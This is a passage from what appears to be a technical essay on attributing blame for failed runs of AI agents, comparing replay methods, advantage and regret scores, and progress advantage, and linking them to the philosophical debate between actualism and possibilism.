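Copying the agent's actions removes the randomness in its choices, but not the randomness in its environment. A payment service may be down for a minute, or a simulated customer may give an unhelpful reply. When the question is whether this particular run would have succeeded, the analyst should keep such events as they were. If the service was down at step 8, it would still have been down had the agent read the invoice more carefully at step 3, so a replay in which the service happens to work should not be credited to the careful reading. Sampling these events again instead estimates how often a run from that position would succeed.

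Reusing the recorded luck changes the scores. In the second coding agent's run, the untested repair had a 0.20 chance of working and failed. With the recorded luck, an unchanged replay is certain to fail again, so the score for running the tests rises from 0.80 to 1.

The log shows only the chance outcome that followed the recorded action, so it doesn't establish whether a different action would have succeeded on the same occasion. In the earlier example, the agent could not run tests and its patch failed. The alternative was a rewrite followed by an untested repair, which works with probability 0.2. Suppose the patch works if a random number u between 0 and 1 is below 0.6. Since the patch failed, u was at least 0.6.

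- If the repair works when u is below 0.2, it would certainly have failed.
- If it works when u is above 0.8, it would have succeeded with probability 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.
- If it depends on a separate random number, the probability is still 0.2.

In all three versions, patches work 60% of the time and repairs 20% of the time. An analyst cannot tell the versions apart from replays, because no run takes both actions on the same occasion, and so has to assume one of them. Tsirtsis and colleagues use the Gumbel-Max model, under which an outcome can change only if the new action makes some other outcome relatively more likely. Rewriting makes failure more likely than patching does, so the model gives the first answer, 0. Triantafyllou and colleagues use the same model for Goofspiel and warn that this choice can significantly affect which actions count as causes.

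Li and colleagues assume the third version. They reuse recorded events only while the state and action match the log, which amounts to assuming that chance events in different situations are independent. They correctly point out that any decision process can be described this way, so the assumption places no limits on the process itself. But the coding example can also be described in the other two ways, and the three descriptions give different answers about the failed run.

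Independence is a poor assumption for the payment service, because its outage does not depend on what the agent has read. Under the rule, any change that affects the state causes a fresh draw, so the service may be working at step 8. A language-model agent's message history never matches the log again after a change, so the rule discards all the recorded luck from that point on. Even the choice of branch name would appear to have contributed to the first coding agent's failure. Such errors cancel out when Li and colleagues average scores over many runs to train agents, but not in a verdict on a single failure.

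### Restoring the exact situation

Reproducing the random outcomes of the recorded run also requires restoring the software's random state. Liu and Lu's 71 failed runs came from AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps such as Spotify and Gmail. They reran the original code in two ways, setting the random-number generator either once at the start, as the declared settings specified, or again before every step. They then compared the printed output, database changes and final verdict with those of the original run.

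| What had to match | Generator set once | Generator reset before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Output, databases and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Databases and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most of the mismatches in the first row came from the expiry times of login tokens, which AppWorld sets at random and which appeared in the printed output. Such differences matter less when the analyst copies the recorded actions, because there is no live agent that might react to the output. Recorded-action replay can therefore tolerate some restoration faults that would disturb an own-policy continuation. It also avoids having to reproduce the agent's random choices, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn may be impossible for models that run on a provider's servers.

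Passing every check does not guarantee that a later action will have the same effect. Liu and Lu added a few calls to the end of one run that had matched on all three checks under both settings. A request for a password-reset code got the same response under both settings but wrote different codes to the database, because the random-number generators had reached different positions. Aligning the generators removed the difference.

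Login tokens caused a more serious problem. When the generator was reset before each step, as in the original log, every login produced the same token. When it was set only once, the run produced 20 different tokens. Liu and Lu then logged out with the latest token and tried to use the first one to read and edit a playlist. Both calls failed when the tokens were identical, because logging out had cancelled the only token, but succeeded when the tokens differed. Liu and Lu wrote these extra calls themselves and tested them on a single run, so the result does not show how often hidden state spoils a replay. But a replay with a changed step also makes calls that the original run never made, and checking against the original log cannot show whether the restored state will handle them correctly.

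## How advantage and regret scores compare with replay

Advantage and regret are the two standard scores for a single decision in reinforcement learning. Each is a two-sided replay score whose definition specifies the replacement action and the continuation policy. Researchers often get these scores from a trained model's estimates instead of from replays, but the estimates still assume a continuation policy.

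### The choices built into each score

Let π be the agent's own policy, and let V_π(s) be its average chance of success from state s. The advantage of an action is the difference between its value and this average:

A(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s)

To measure advantage by replay, the analyst restores state s many times. The agent repeats the recorded action in half of the replays and decides again in the other half, then continues under its own policy in all of them. The replacement is therefore the agent's average choice in that state. Advantage has the opposite sign to the two-sided score, so a step that deserves blame has a negative advantage.

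Regret uses the values under optimal play:

R(s, a) = V_opt(s) − Q_opt(s, a)

This is Murphy's regret function, where V_opt(s) is the value of the best action. It corresponds to a replay that replaces the step with the best action and then continues optimally. Regret cannot be negative, because no action is better than the best one. In the coding example, the rewrite is the best action under optimal continuation, so its regret is 0. The earlier table gave −0.40 for replacing it with the patch, which is a worse action under the same continuation.

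Some methods use the word "advantage" for a score that does not distinguish between steps. GRPO, a common method for training language models, runs the model several times on the same task and compares each outcome with the group's average. GRPO then gives every step of a run the same advantage, as *My FAULT* (2026) points out. The coding agent succeeds 32.5% of the time, so in a large group every step of its failed run, including the choice of branch name, would get about −0.325 before any rescaling.

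### Why the scores add up

Let the states of a run be s_1 to s_n, and define the value after the last step as the outcome y. The change in the agent's prospects from one state to the next has two parts:

V_π(s_{t+1}) − V_π(s_t) = [Q_π(s_t, a_t) − V_π(s_t)] + [V_π(s_{t+1}) − Q_π(s_t, a_t)]

The first bracket is the advantage. The second is the luck of the environment, meaning how much better the new state is than the agent could have expected after that action. When we add up all the steps, the intermediate values cancel and leave

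y − V_π(s_1) = sum of advantages + sum of luck

Li and colleagues attribute this division into skill and luck to a 2024 paper by Hsiao-Ru Pan and Bernhard Schölkopf, who estimate the terms by fitting the equation to recorded runs. The same cancellation works for regret, with luck now measured in optimal values as V_opt(s_{t+1}) − Q_opt(s_t, a_t):

V_opt(s_1) − y = sum of regrets − sum of luck

Luck has a minus sign here because good luck brings the outcome closer to the best achievable value. The table applies both equations to three ways the coding agent can fail.

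| Failed run | Advantages | Luck, own policy | Regrets | Luck, optimal play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite, skip, submit | −0.275, −0.05, 0 | 0 | 0, 0.80, 0.20 | 0 |
| Rewrite, test, submit | −0.275, 0.05, −0.10 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| Patch | 0.275 | −0.60 | 0.40 | −0.60 |

The advantages and luck in each row add up to −0.325, because the agent started with a 0.325 chance of success and ended with none. The regrets minus luck add up to 1, because a perfect agent would have succeeded every time.

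In the recorded run of rewrite, skip and submit, the rewrite lowers the agent's chance of success from 0.325 to 0.05. Skipping the tests lowers it to 0. Submitting doesn't change it, because this agent never repairs untested code.

In the last row, the agent chose the patch and the patch failed. The patch was the agent's better choice according to the advantage score, so the failure was bad luck. The agent is still responsible for 0.40 according to regret, because a perfect agent would have rewritten the function and made the rewrite work.

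That row also shows a risk in looking for the largest drop in an agent's chance of success, as Shen and colleagues did. The drop from one state to the next includes luck as well as the advantage. Here the agent's chance falls from 0.325 to 0 even though its decision was good. Same-action replays separate luck from advantage, because each replay resamples the environment's randomness and the average result is Q_π(s, a).

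### From single runs to whole policies

Luck averages out to zero over many runs, because an action's value is defined as the average value of the states that follow it. The agent's average total regret is therefore the gap between its own success rate and the best achievable one. For the coding agent, this gap is 1 − 0.325 = 0.675. Adding up the regret from individual decisions gives the same figure. The agent patches half the time, with a regret of 0.40, and rewrites the other half, after which its later mistakes add an average regret of 0.95, so the total is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.675.

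Averaging advantages over the agent's own runs gives zero, because the agent is neither better nor worse than itself. The average is more informative when the runs come from a different policy, ρ, while the advantages still refer to the old one:

V_ρ(s_1) − V_π(s_1) = average over runs of ρ of the sum of A_π(s_t, a_t)

This is the performance difference lemma, which Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002. The statement about regret is the special case where π is the optimal policy and ρ is the agent, so each advantage is the regret with its sign reversed.

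The lemma also shows how far a developer can rely on old scores after retraining. Suppose the new coding agent always rewrites, tests and repairs, so it always succeeds. Under the old agent's values, the advantages of these three actions are −0.275, 0.05 and 0.90, which add up to the improvement of 0.675. The old scores therefore give the correct total along the new agent's runs, even though the rewrite still has a negative score, as if it were a mistake.

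### Habitual errors

Suppose an agent has two options and takes the worse one with probability p. If the better option is worth d more under the agent's own policy, the advantage of the worse one is

A = −(1 − p) × d

In the recorded run, p is 0.5 for the rewrite, 0.5 for skipping the tests and 1 for submitting untested code. The corresponding values of d are 0.55, 0.10 and 0.20, and the formula gives −0.275, −0.05 and 0.

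The factor 1 − p brings the advantage of an error closer to 0 the more often the agent makes it. If the agent makes the error every time, the advantage is 0, so the score fails to detect the error, just as resampling does. The run of rewrite, test and submit is close to this case, because the agent submits the code even though it has test results that show where the bug is. This choice has a regret of 1, since a repair would certainly have worked. Its advantage is only −0.10, because the agent ignores test results nine times out of ten.

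This is reasonable if the question is why one run failed when others succeeded, because a habit present in every run cannot explain the difference between them. But it is a poor way to find what is wrong with the agent, and it does not work at all on tasks the agent never solves. That is partly why Setlur and colleagues had a second model finish the solutions.

Regret does not depend on p, so it counts a habitual error in full, but it requires the analyst to know the best actions.

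### The best replacement, followed by the agent's own policy

An analyst can also combine the best replacement with the agent's own policy:

M(s, a) = max_b Q_π(s, b) − Q_π(s, a)

This mixed score measures how much the agent would have gained from the best possible correction at one step if it then continued as usual. Own-policy replays with a proposed correction, such as those in the simulated online shop, estimate this score if that correction is the best one available. For an agent with two options, the score of the worse option is d, without the factor 1 − p.

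| Replacement | Continuation | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's average choice (advantage, sign reversed) | Own policy | 0.275 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Best action (mixed score) | Own policy | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Agent's average choice | Optimal | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Best action (regret) | Optimal | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 |

Whether the rewrite or the skipped tests rank first depends on the continuation, but the replacement also affects the ranking. Under the agent's own policy, submitting without a repair ranks last when the analyst compares it with the agent's average choice, and second when the comparison is with the best action.

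The mixed scores do not add up to a meaningful total, because the agent never had a 0.85 chance of success to lose. The rewrite leaves the agent with a 0.05 chance of success, but the comparison at step 2 starts from 0.10, the value of running the tests, and each such gap adds to the sum. The corrections also overlap, because an agent that had chosen the patch would have had no rewrite to test or repair. The mixed score can therefore be used to choose a single correction, but not to divide the blame.

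Both the mixed score and regret involve picking the action with the highest estimated value, and that value tends to be too high when it comes from a small number of replays. Suppose four replacements each succeed 30% of the time, and the analyst replays each five times. On average, the most successful of the four will succeed in about 51% of its replays by chance. The analyst can avoid this error by choosing the best replacement with one set of replays and measuring it with another, as Haiyue Zhang did in the household experiments. Advantage compares the recorded action with an average, so it does not have this bias.

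### Counterfactual regret in poker

The word "regret" does not always imply optimal play afterwards. In 2007 Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimisation, an algorithm that became the basis of many strong poker programs. At each decision, it compares every available action b with the player's current strategy π:

Q_π(s, b) − V_π(s)

Counterfactual regret takes the difference between the value of choosing action b and the value of following the player's current strategy. It multiplies this difference by the probability that the cards and the other players' moves would lead to that decision if the player did everything possible to reach it. This assumption about the player's earlier moves is the counterfactual part. After action b, the player returns to its current strategy, so the continuation is the player's own policy.

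Counterfactual regret is therefore closer to advantage than to Murphy's regret, but it scores the action the player could have taken. The coding run has no opponents and no chance events before any of the three decisions, so the multiplier is 1. The counterfactual regret is 0.275 for not patching, 0.05 for not testing and 0.20 for not repairing. The last figure is positive even though the agent never repairs untested code. Subtracting the advantages of the recorded actions from these figures gives the mixed scores of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.20.

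The poker algorithm adds up the regrets from many rounds, shifting the strategy towards actions with positive totals and recalculating the values each round. If it trained the coding agent, it would favour the patch at first. It would still keep improving the decisions that follow a rewrite, because the multiplier doesn't depend on how often the agent itself chooses to rewrite. As the agent learned to test and repair, the value of the rewrite would rise and eventually exceed that of the patch. Own-policy scores can thus lead to very good play when the algorithm keeps updating them, but an analyst who explains one failure normally calculates them only once.

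### Skill and luck in a single run

Li and colleagues designed a task to test whether a score distinguishes skill from luck. The agent's first action selects one of two branches. On the skill branch, one choice of last action always wins and the other always loses. On the luck branch, a coin flip decides the result, whatever the agent does. The actions in between have no effect, and the agent chooses at random throughout.

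Suppose the agent wins on the luck branch. Its last action correctly gets an advantage of 0, because the chance of winning was one half with either choice. The remaining 0.5 counts as luck. Many other credit-assignment methods reward the last action simply because a win followed it. Among the methods that Li and colleagues compared, only advantage and their own Shapley method gave it zero.

Suppose the agent wins on the skill branch. Its last action has an advantage of 0.5, but its first action has an advantage of 0 because a random agent wins half the time on either branch. In this run, though, the agent made the winning choice at the end. Given that choice, the skill branch was certain to win, while the luck branch would have won only half the time. Li and colleagues argue that the first action deserves credit for this difference, and that advantage does not reflect it because advantage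 is not calculated for a particular run.

Recorded-action replay does show the difference, because changing the first action while keeping the last lowers the chance of winning from 1 to 0.5. Li and colleagues' Shapley value lies between the two results. In a version of the task without discounting, redrawing only the first action lowers the chance of winning by 0.25, while redrawing only the last, or both, lowers it by 0.5. Averaging each action's effect over the two possible orders of redrawing gives 0.125 for the first action and 0.375 for the last.

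Whether the first action deserves credit depends on what the score is for. An advantage of 0 is a fair judgement of the decision to take the skill branch, because the agent was no more likely to win there than on the luck branch, but it is a poor explanation of why this run won. Regret is measured against a perfect agent, which would always win on the skill branch, so choosing the luck branch has a regret of 0.5 even when the coin flip goes well.

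Li and colleagues also used the task to train agents, in a version with 100 steps and noise in the rewards. Without noise, several existing methods did as well as theirs or better. When the noise had a standard deviation of 3, their method did best, and PPO, a standard algorithm that trains on advantages, failed to learn the task. They explain this by the fact that the same noise appears in both the recorded and the changed run and cancels out. This is a good reason to use their scores for training in noisy environments, but it does not show that the scores are better for explaining a single failure.

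### Progress advantage

Replays are expensive, and some actions, like sending an email, are impossible to take back. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, propose a score that needs no replays at all. They take two versions of the same language model, one from after reinforcement learning and one from before it, and call the earlier version the reference. Each token, or word fragment, that the agent wrote gets the score

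log π(a | s) − log π_ref(a | s)

where π is the trained model and π_ref is the reference. If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.30 and the reference gives it 0.10, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. If the probabilities are the other way round, it is −1.1. The token scores are then combined into one score for the step, for example by taking their mean or their minimum. The step with the lowest score gets the blame.

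Oh and colleagues call this quantity progress advantage, because of a mathematical result about how such models are trained. Reinforcement learning for language models usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the reference. The policy that best balances reward against this penalty satisfies

β log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(b | s) exp(Q(s, b)/β)

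where the sum runs over all possible actions b, and Q and V include the penalty for later steps. Oh and colleagues prove that the first equation holds even when users and tools respond unpredictably. The intuition is that training makes an action more likely in proportion to how much better it turned out to be than the alternatives.

The value V(s) in this formula lies between the average action value under the reference model and the value of the best action. Suppose the reference model gives equal probability to two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0.20. With β = 0.1, the right-hand side for the worse action is −0.73. As β approaches zero, it approaches −0.80, the negative of the regret. As β grows, it approaches −0.40, the action's value minus the reference model's average.

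The continuation policy in this score is the trained model's own policy, and the values refer to the rewards it received in training. When one model scores another model's run, the score is at best a forecast of how the scoring model would have done after each step. The scoring model then serves as a fixed reference policy, and the result may differ from the failed agent's own advantage. For example, GPT-4o agents produced the failed runs in the 2025 benchmark Who&When, but Oh and colleagues scored them with smaller open models.

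The equation also assumes that training found the best policy and that the analyst has the actual reference model. Developers seldom publish intermediate versions, so Oh and colleagues mostly used the original base models. Some training methods have no explicit penalty and only limit how far the policy can move. For these, Oh and colleagues show that the trained model stays close to its reference, which is weaker than showing that the equation holds. This method can miss habitual errors too, because the score is 0 for any error that both versions of the model are equally likely to make.

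The progress advantage score does contain information about whole runs. Oh and colleagues had models attempt each task eight times and used the score to pick one attempt. Averaged over four agent benchmarks, the picked attempts succeeded 62.1% of the time for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 54.7% for an average attempt. For the smaller Gemma4-4B, the figures were 38.8% and 33.1%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use whichever way of combining the token scores worked best in each setting.

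Finding the failing step is harder. On the 184 failed runs in Who&When, progress advantage approached the accuracy of AgenTracer, a model trained for this task on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps. It rivalled AgenTracer on runs from a hand-built agent system, but not on those from automatically generated systems. A variant that averages over the most likely tokens at each position sometimes did better. Oh and colleagues cut long runs down to their last 16,384 tokens, so the method cannot locate earlier errors.

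Matching a specialised model means little on a task so hard that both do badly. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore recommends comparing any method with rules that ignore what the agent did, such as always naming the first or last step. On Who&When, *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) found that choosing a step at random is right 13.7% of the time and choosing the first step 11.5%. The best method in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, which introduced the benchmark, reached 14.2%, hardly better than chance.

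Newer methods do much better. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) look for steps with unusual internal representations in a language model, then assign part of the blame to the earlier steps that the model attends to. With Qwen3.5-9B, this method identified the right step in 47.6% of runs from automatically generated systems and 34.5% of runs from the hand-built system. Their comparison did not include progress advantage.

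All of these accuracies measure agreement with a human label for the failing step. A method could often agree with the labels even if its scores were poor estimates of any advantage. To test whether progress advantage estimates an advantage, researchers would have to replay runs from the same states, with the scoring model making the later decisions, and compare the measured values with the scores.

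## Whether an agent's later failings count against an earlier choice

The coding agent's rewrite looks like the best move if the agent then tests and repairs it, but like a mistake if the agent keeps its usual habits. Moral philosophers have debated a human version of this problem since the 1970s.

Professor Procrastinate receives an invitation to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting off the review and never write it, which is the worst outcome. If he declines, someone less suitable will do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), Holly Smith (then Holly Goldman) introduced the case in 1978. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter used a version of it in 1986 to argue that Procrastinate ought to decline.

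Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, who hold that the value of an option depends on what the agent would in fact do after taking it. Procrastinate would not write the review if he accepted. Possibilists hold that an agent ought to take an option if it belongs to the best series of acts the agent can perform from then on. Procrastinate can accept and then write, so he ought to accept. Both sides agree that he could write the review but wouldn't. They disagree about whether the fact that he wouldn't write it affects what he ought to do now.

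### Arguments for and against each view

The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to the worst result. If Procrastinate does his supposed duty and accepts, nobody reviews the book. Possibilists must give the same answer even if someone will die as a result of his delay. They reply that he has an unconditional duty to accept and write, and a conditional duty to decline given that he won't write.

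Actualism has the opposite problem, since it lets people's bad habits excuse them from duties. A diligent professor would have to accept the invitation, while Procrastinate may refuse it because he is lazy. In a more extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualists have to conclude that he ought to kill one person today, although he could easily kill nobody. They answer that ignoring what he will do would do too much harm. If he spares today's victim, he could take the best course open to him and kill nobody, but he would in fact take the worst and kill ten people tomorrow.

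Possibilism can also be too lenient. Timmerman and Swenson (2019), in *How to Be an Actualist and Blame People*, describe Larry, who can save three lives tomorrow by donating $500. He believes he will donate only if he spends this evening reading the philosopher Peter Singer, though he could donate without reading. Larry hates philosophy and would rather play video games, which would also give his opponents a little pleasure. The best thing he could do is play tonight and donate tomorrow, so on the possibilist view he should play, but most people would blame him for not reading.

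Possibilists can keep the principle that anyone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. Jackson and Pargetter reject it. They think Procrastinate ought to accept and write, because that is better than any other complete course of action, but they deny that he ought to accept. This seems to leave him with duties he can't fulfil together. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their reply that he can still do everything he ought. If he accepted and wrote the review, it would be false that he would fail to write it after accepting, and he would have had no duty to decline.

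### The rewrite as a test case

In the coding example, each view leads to the same conclusion about the rewrite as the corresponding replay. The agent would succeed 5% of the time after a rewrite and 60% of the time after a patch, so an actualist would say it ought to patch. A possibilist would say it ought to rewrite, because rewriting, testing and repairing always works. Both would agree that once the agent had rewritten the function, it should have run the tests.

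Actualism needs one adjustment to match own-policy continuation, because philosophers in this debate usually assume there is a fact about what Procrastinate would do, while the coding agent chooses partly at random. Portmore's *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Control* allows for chance by stating actualism in terms of prospects, which are probability distributions over what might happen after each option. If the agent should prefer the prospect with the higher expected value, an actualist compares the same numbers as an analyst using own-policy continuation.

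Possibilism fits optimal continuation less exactly. Most of the debate concerns objective duties, which depend on all the relevant facts, including those the agent doesn't know, such as the location of the bug. An objective possibilist judges the agent much as someone would by having a model that has seen the solution take over the replay. Murphy's regret, which lets later choices depend only on what the decision-maker has observed, is closer to Michael Zimmerman's version of possibilism, which uses expected value.

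Larry's case also has a counterpart in replay. Suppose the coding agent, after the rewrite, can write itself a reminder that makes it certain to test and repair. If the agent continues under its own policy, the reminder raises its chance of success from 0.05 to 1. Under optimal continuation, the reminder scores 0 because an agent that never forgets doesn't need one. An analyst who uses only optimal continuation will therefore never blame an agent for failing to guard against its own weaknesses.

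In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), Jackson and Pargetter distinguish how to evaluate options from how to select the options to compare. Actualism answers the first question, while the answer to the second depends on what one wants to know. In a replay, the continuation policy determines each option's value, and the analyst selects the options by deciding which steps to change. If the analyst forces only the rewrite and then lets the agent continue, the rewrite is worth 0.05. If the analyst forces the rewrite, the tests and the repair together, the value is 1, because no decisions remain. The analyst can therefore find the possibilist's plan by changing several steps at once, while keeping the agent's own policy as the continuation policy.

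The set of options matters even at a single step. In one of Portmore's examples, Alice is about to give a rival a glass of arsenic. She could instead give the rival water, or drain cleaner, which would injure but not kill. An actualist who compares each option only with what Alice would otherwise do must conclude that she ought to serve drain cleaner. Comparing all the options at once gives the sensible answer, water. A positive two-sided score likewise shows only that the replacement was better than what the agent did, not that it was a good choice.

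### What the agent can secure now

Actualists treat an agent's present and future choices differently. Cohen and Timmerman (2016), in *Actualism Has Control Issues*, illustrate this with Suzy, a sadistic doctor who can cure a patient completely with two shots of one drug or partially with two shots of another. If she starts the complete cure, she won't give the second shot, and the patient will die. If she starts the partial cure, she will finish it. She is in fact about to give no shots.

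An actualist says Suzy ought to start the partial cure because she would abandon the complete cure later. The actualist takes that later failing as given, but not the fact that she is about to do nothing. Cohen and Timmerman find this difference arbitrary if she has the same control over both choices now. They would take her later choices as given only when her present intentions cannot change them.

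Own-policy continuation has the same asymmetry, since the analyst overrides the agent's choice at one step and accepts its later choices. The asymmetry is easier to justify in an experiment than in ethics, because the analyst wants to know the effect of changing one step and does not have to claim that the agent had less control over the other steps.

Securitists consider what an agent can secure by its present intentions. Portmore's example of Professor Malice shows how this differs from plain actualism. Malice, like Procrastinate, is invited to review a book, but he dislikes the author and will write an unfair review if he accepts. The outcome is worth 100 if he accepts and writes a fair review, −100 if he accepts and doesn't, and 75 if he declines. Unlike Procrastinate, Malice always does what he intends, so he would write a fair review if he decided now to write one. Portmore concludes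 that he ought to accept. Securitists would tell Procrastinate to decline if he would break any resolution he made now.

To apply this test to the coding agent, the analyst has to change the agent's plan as well as its action. At step 1, the agent would rewrite the function and write down that it will run the tests and repair the bug. It would then continue under its own policy, with the plan in its message history. Suppose that, with this plan, the agent runs the tests 90% of the time and, when it does, repairs the bug 90% of the time. The rewrite then succeeds with probability 0.81 and is the right choice. If both figures are 70%, the probability is 0.49 and the patch is better.

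This conflicts with Canale and Soulis's practice of removing free text from replacement actions so that it can't steer the agent. A securitist would want to measure that steering, provided the agent could have formed the plan itself. Portmore's 2011 version of securitism also requires the attitudes behind the plan to be permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who will eat a healthy dinner only if he believes, irrationally, that his life depends on it. He has no duty to believe this, so the healthy dinner is not securable in the required sense. By analogy, it would be fair to insert a plan sampled from the coding agent, but not a false warning that skipping the tests will destroy the company's data.

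Securitism still faces some of the original objections. If nothing the murderer could intend now would stop him from killing ten people tomorrow, securitists must tell him to kill one today. Critics add that people with bad enough characters still escape duties they could have fulfilled.

### Two kinds of "ought"

Hybrid views combine parts of actualism and possibilism by distinguishing an "ought" that agrees with possibilism from a practical "ought" that takes the agent's failings into account. Timmerman explains that, in the practical sense, someone may have to do something wrong now to avoid doing something worse later. Procrastinate practically ought to decline, but he still falls short of what morality requires, because he could accept and write. In *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, Cohen and Timmerman argue that some form of hybridism is the most plausible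 position.

For a replay, this suggests reporting scores from both own-policy and optimal continuation. The analyst doesn't have to decide which verdict on the rewrite is true, but must say which score to use for which purpose. Averaging the first step's two scores, 0.55 and −0.40, would serve neither purpose.

Michael McKinsey proposed a finer division in 1979, with a separate level of obligation for every course of action better than the one the agent takes. The failed coding run was rewrite, skip and submit, which never succeeds. The agent therefore violated three obligations:

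1. Rewrite, test and repair, which always succeeds.
2. Patch, which succeeds 60% of the time.
3. Rewrite, skip the tests and repair anyway, which succeeds 20% of the time.

If the agent can't learn to test and repair reliably, a developer can use a list like this to find the next best correction, which is to make the agent patch. But the list ranks whole runs and doesn't divide the blame among their steps.

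### Probabilities of free choices

*Probabilism* (2023) rejects an assumption that both sides usually make, that there are facts about what an agent would freely do later. It argues that a choice is free only if nothing has settled it beforehand. If it were already true that Procrastinate would not write the review, his failure to write it would not be free. There can only be a probability that he would write it, and he ought to choose the option with the highest expected value given such probabilities.

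The paper's example is Stella, who has to give a patient two injections. Both together cure him, but the first alone kills him. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she will give the second after giving the first. If she gives neither, the patient stays ill but survives in one version of the case, and dies of his illness the next day in the other.

| If she gives neither injection | Value of both | Value of the first only | Value of neither | Expected value of giving the first |
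|---|---|---|---|---|
| He stays ill | 10 | −10,000 | 0 | **−8,999** |
| He dies tomorrow | 10 | −10,000 | −9,999 | **−8,999** |

Stella should therefore give no injections in the first version and start the treatment in the second, where the patient has almost nothing to lose. If she were certain to withhold the second injection, actualists would tell her not to start in either version, and possibilists would tell her to start in both.

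An actualist who uses Portmore's prospects can do the same calculation, so it alone doesn't distinguish the two positions. The same calculation also gives an own-policy action value, so the coding agent should rewrite only if its chance of finishing the job is above 0.60.

Stella's two cases also show why it matters how the analyst grades failures. In the coding example, every failed run scores 0. If an unrepaired rewrite breaks a program that customers are using, while a failed patch leaves the old fault in place, the rewrite needs a chance of success above 0.60 to be worth the risk.

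The argument about freedom is harder to apply to programs. A program that samples its output with a pseudo-random number generator is deterministic once its seed is fixed, so by this argument its later choices were never free. The expected values are still useful because the analyst can estimate them by counting replays, without settling whether the agent is free.

### From duty to blame

All these views assume that an agent ought to do only what it can do. If Stella were unable to give the second injection, actualists and possibilists would agree that she should not give the first. Whether a possibilist should favour the rewrite therefore depends on whether the coding agent can test and repair the code. It does both after 5% of its rewrites, which suggests that it can. It never repairs untested code, so whether it can do that is less clear. Smith proposed in 1978 that people can do something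 later if they would do it, supposing they now wanted to. For a language model, the nearest test may be to instruct it to make the repair, but a success would show only that the model has the skill, not that it could have chosen to use it without the instruction.

The debate is also about what the agent should do, while a developer reading a failure report has to decide what to change. Possibilists already draw a similar distinction between what an agent should do and what others should advise him to do. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, accepts that a friend who knows Procrastinate won't write the review should tell him to decline. He compares the friend to someone advising a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If lives depend on the child turning right, the adviser should tell him to turn left. The advice is false, but giving it is the best the adviser can do.

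A developer who can correct only the first step is in the friend's position. Even a possibilist could tell the developer to make the agent patch, and still hold that the agent itself ought to rewrite, test and repair. So own-policy continuation can be the right way to choose a correction, whichever side is right about the agent's duty.

People can blame two agents differently even when the same change would have made no difference to the outcome in either case. Timmerman and Swenson describe John, who sees a child drowning and is too lazy to attempt a rescue. In one version, if he had jumped in, he would have remembered an appointment halfway and freely turned back. In another, sharks he didn't know about would have killed him before he reached the child. The child would have died either way, so an own-policy replay gives his decision to stay on the beach a score of 0 in both versions. Yet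 John seems to be to blame for the death only in the first. Optimal continuation reproduces this judgement, because John could have saved the child in the first version by swimming on, but nothing he could have done would have saved the child in the second.

Timmerman and Swenson argue that actualists can accept this too, though it seems to favor possibilism. They propose that someone is to blame for a bad outcome if they meet the usual conditions of knowledge, a series of acts would have prevented the outcome, and, given what they believed, each act would have been a duty once the earlier ones were done. John believed he could save the child, so he had a duty to jump in, and then to keep swimming. An actualist about duty can therefore judge blame by what the agent could have done. This means the choice between actualism and possibilism doesn't settle which continuation an analyst should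 use to assign blame.

Timmerman and Swenson also consider tracing blame back to earlier choices. John may be responsible for the death because years of selfish decisions made him someone who would turn back. A coding agent that ignores test results usually learned to do so in training, before the recorded run began, so tracing would lead to the people who trained it. Replaying the run can't show which of their decisions was at fault.

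## How much of a step's effect passes through later decisions

Changing a step can affect the outcome directly, by changing the state of the world, and indirectly, by changing what the agent or anyone else involved decides to do next. Own-policy continuation includes both, so it measures what statisticians call the total effect. Recorded-action replay copies the later decisions from the log, so it measures only the direct effect.

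Most replay methods for language-model agents, including those that *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) surveys, measure a step's total effect. The score includes whatever later decisions add or take away, but does not show how much that is.

### Total and direct effects

Which effect to measure depends on the decision it will inform. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may strengthen or weaken the drug. The total effect shows whether the drug benefits patients with their present habits, but deciding whether to encourage aspirin during treatment requires the drug's direct effect, measured once with aspirin and once without.

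A direct effect may also carry over better to new settings. In another of Pearl's examples, a birth-control pill is suspected of causing blood clots, but it also prevents pregnancies, which can themselves cause clots. The pill's total effect depends on how likely the women were to become pregnant, while its direct effect is a stable biological fact. A similar argument supports using a fixed reference policy.

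Pearl distinguishes the controlled direct effect, for which the analyst holds later decisions at chosen values, from the natural direct effect, for which the analyst holds them at whatever they would have been without the change. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when given a drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the drug is zero, because the patient would have taken no aspirin without it. The controlled direct effect is not zero if the analyst has the patient take aspirin in both cases.

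Running the tests in the coding example is similar, because tests help only if the agent then repairs the code. The table splits the own-policy scores for the failed run (rewrite, skip, submit).

| Replacement | Total effect | Direct effect, later actions as recorded | Through later decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
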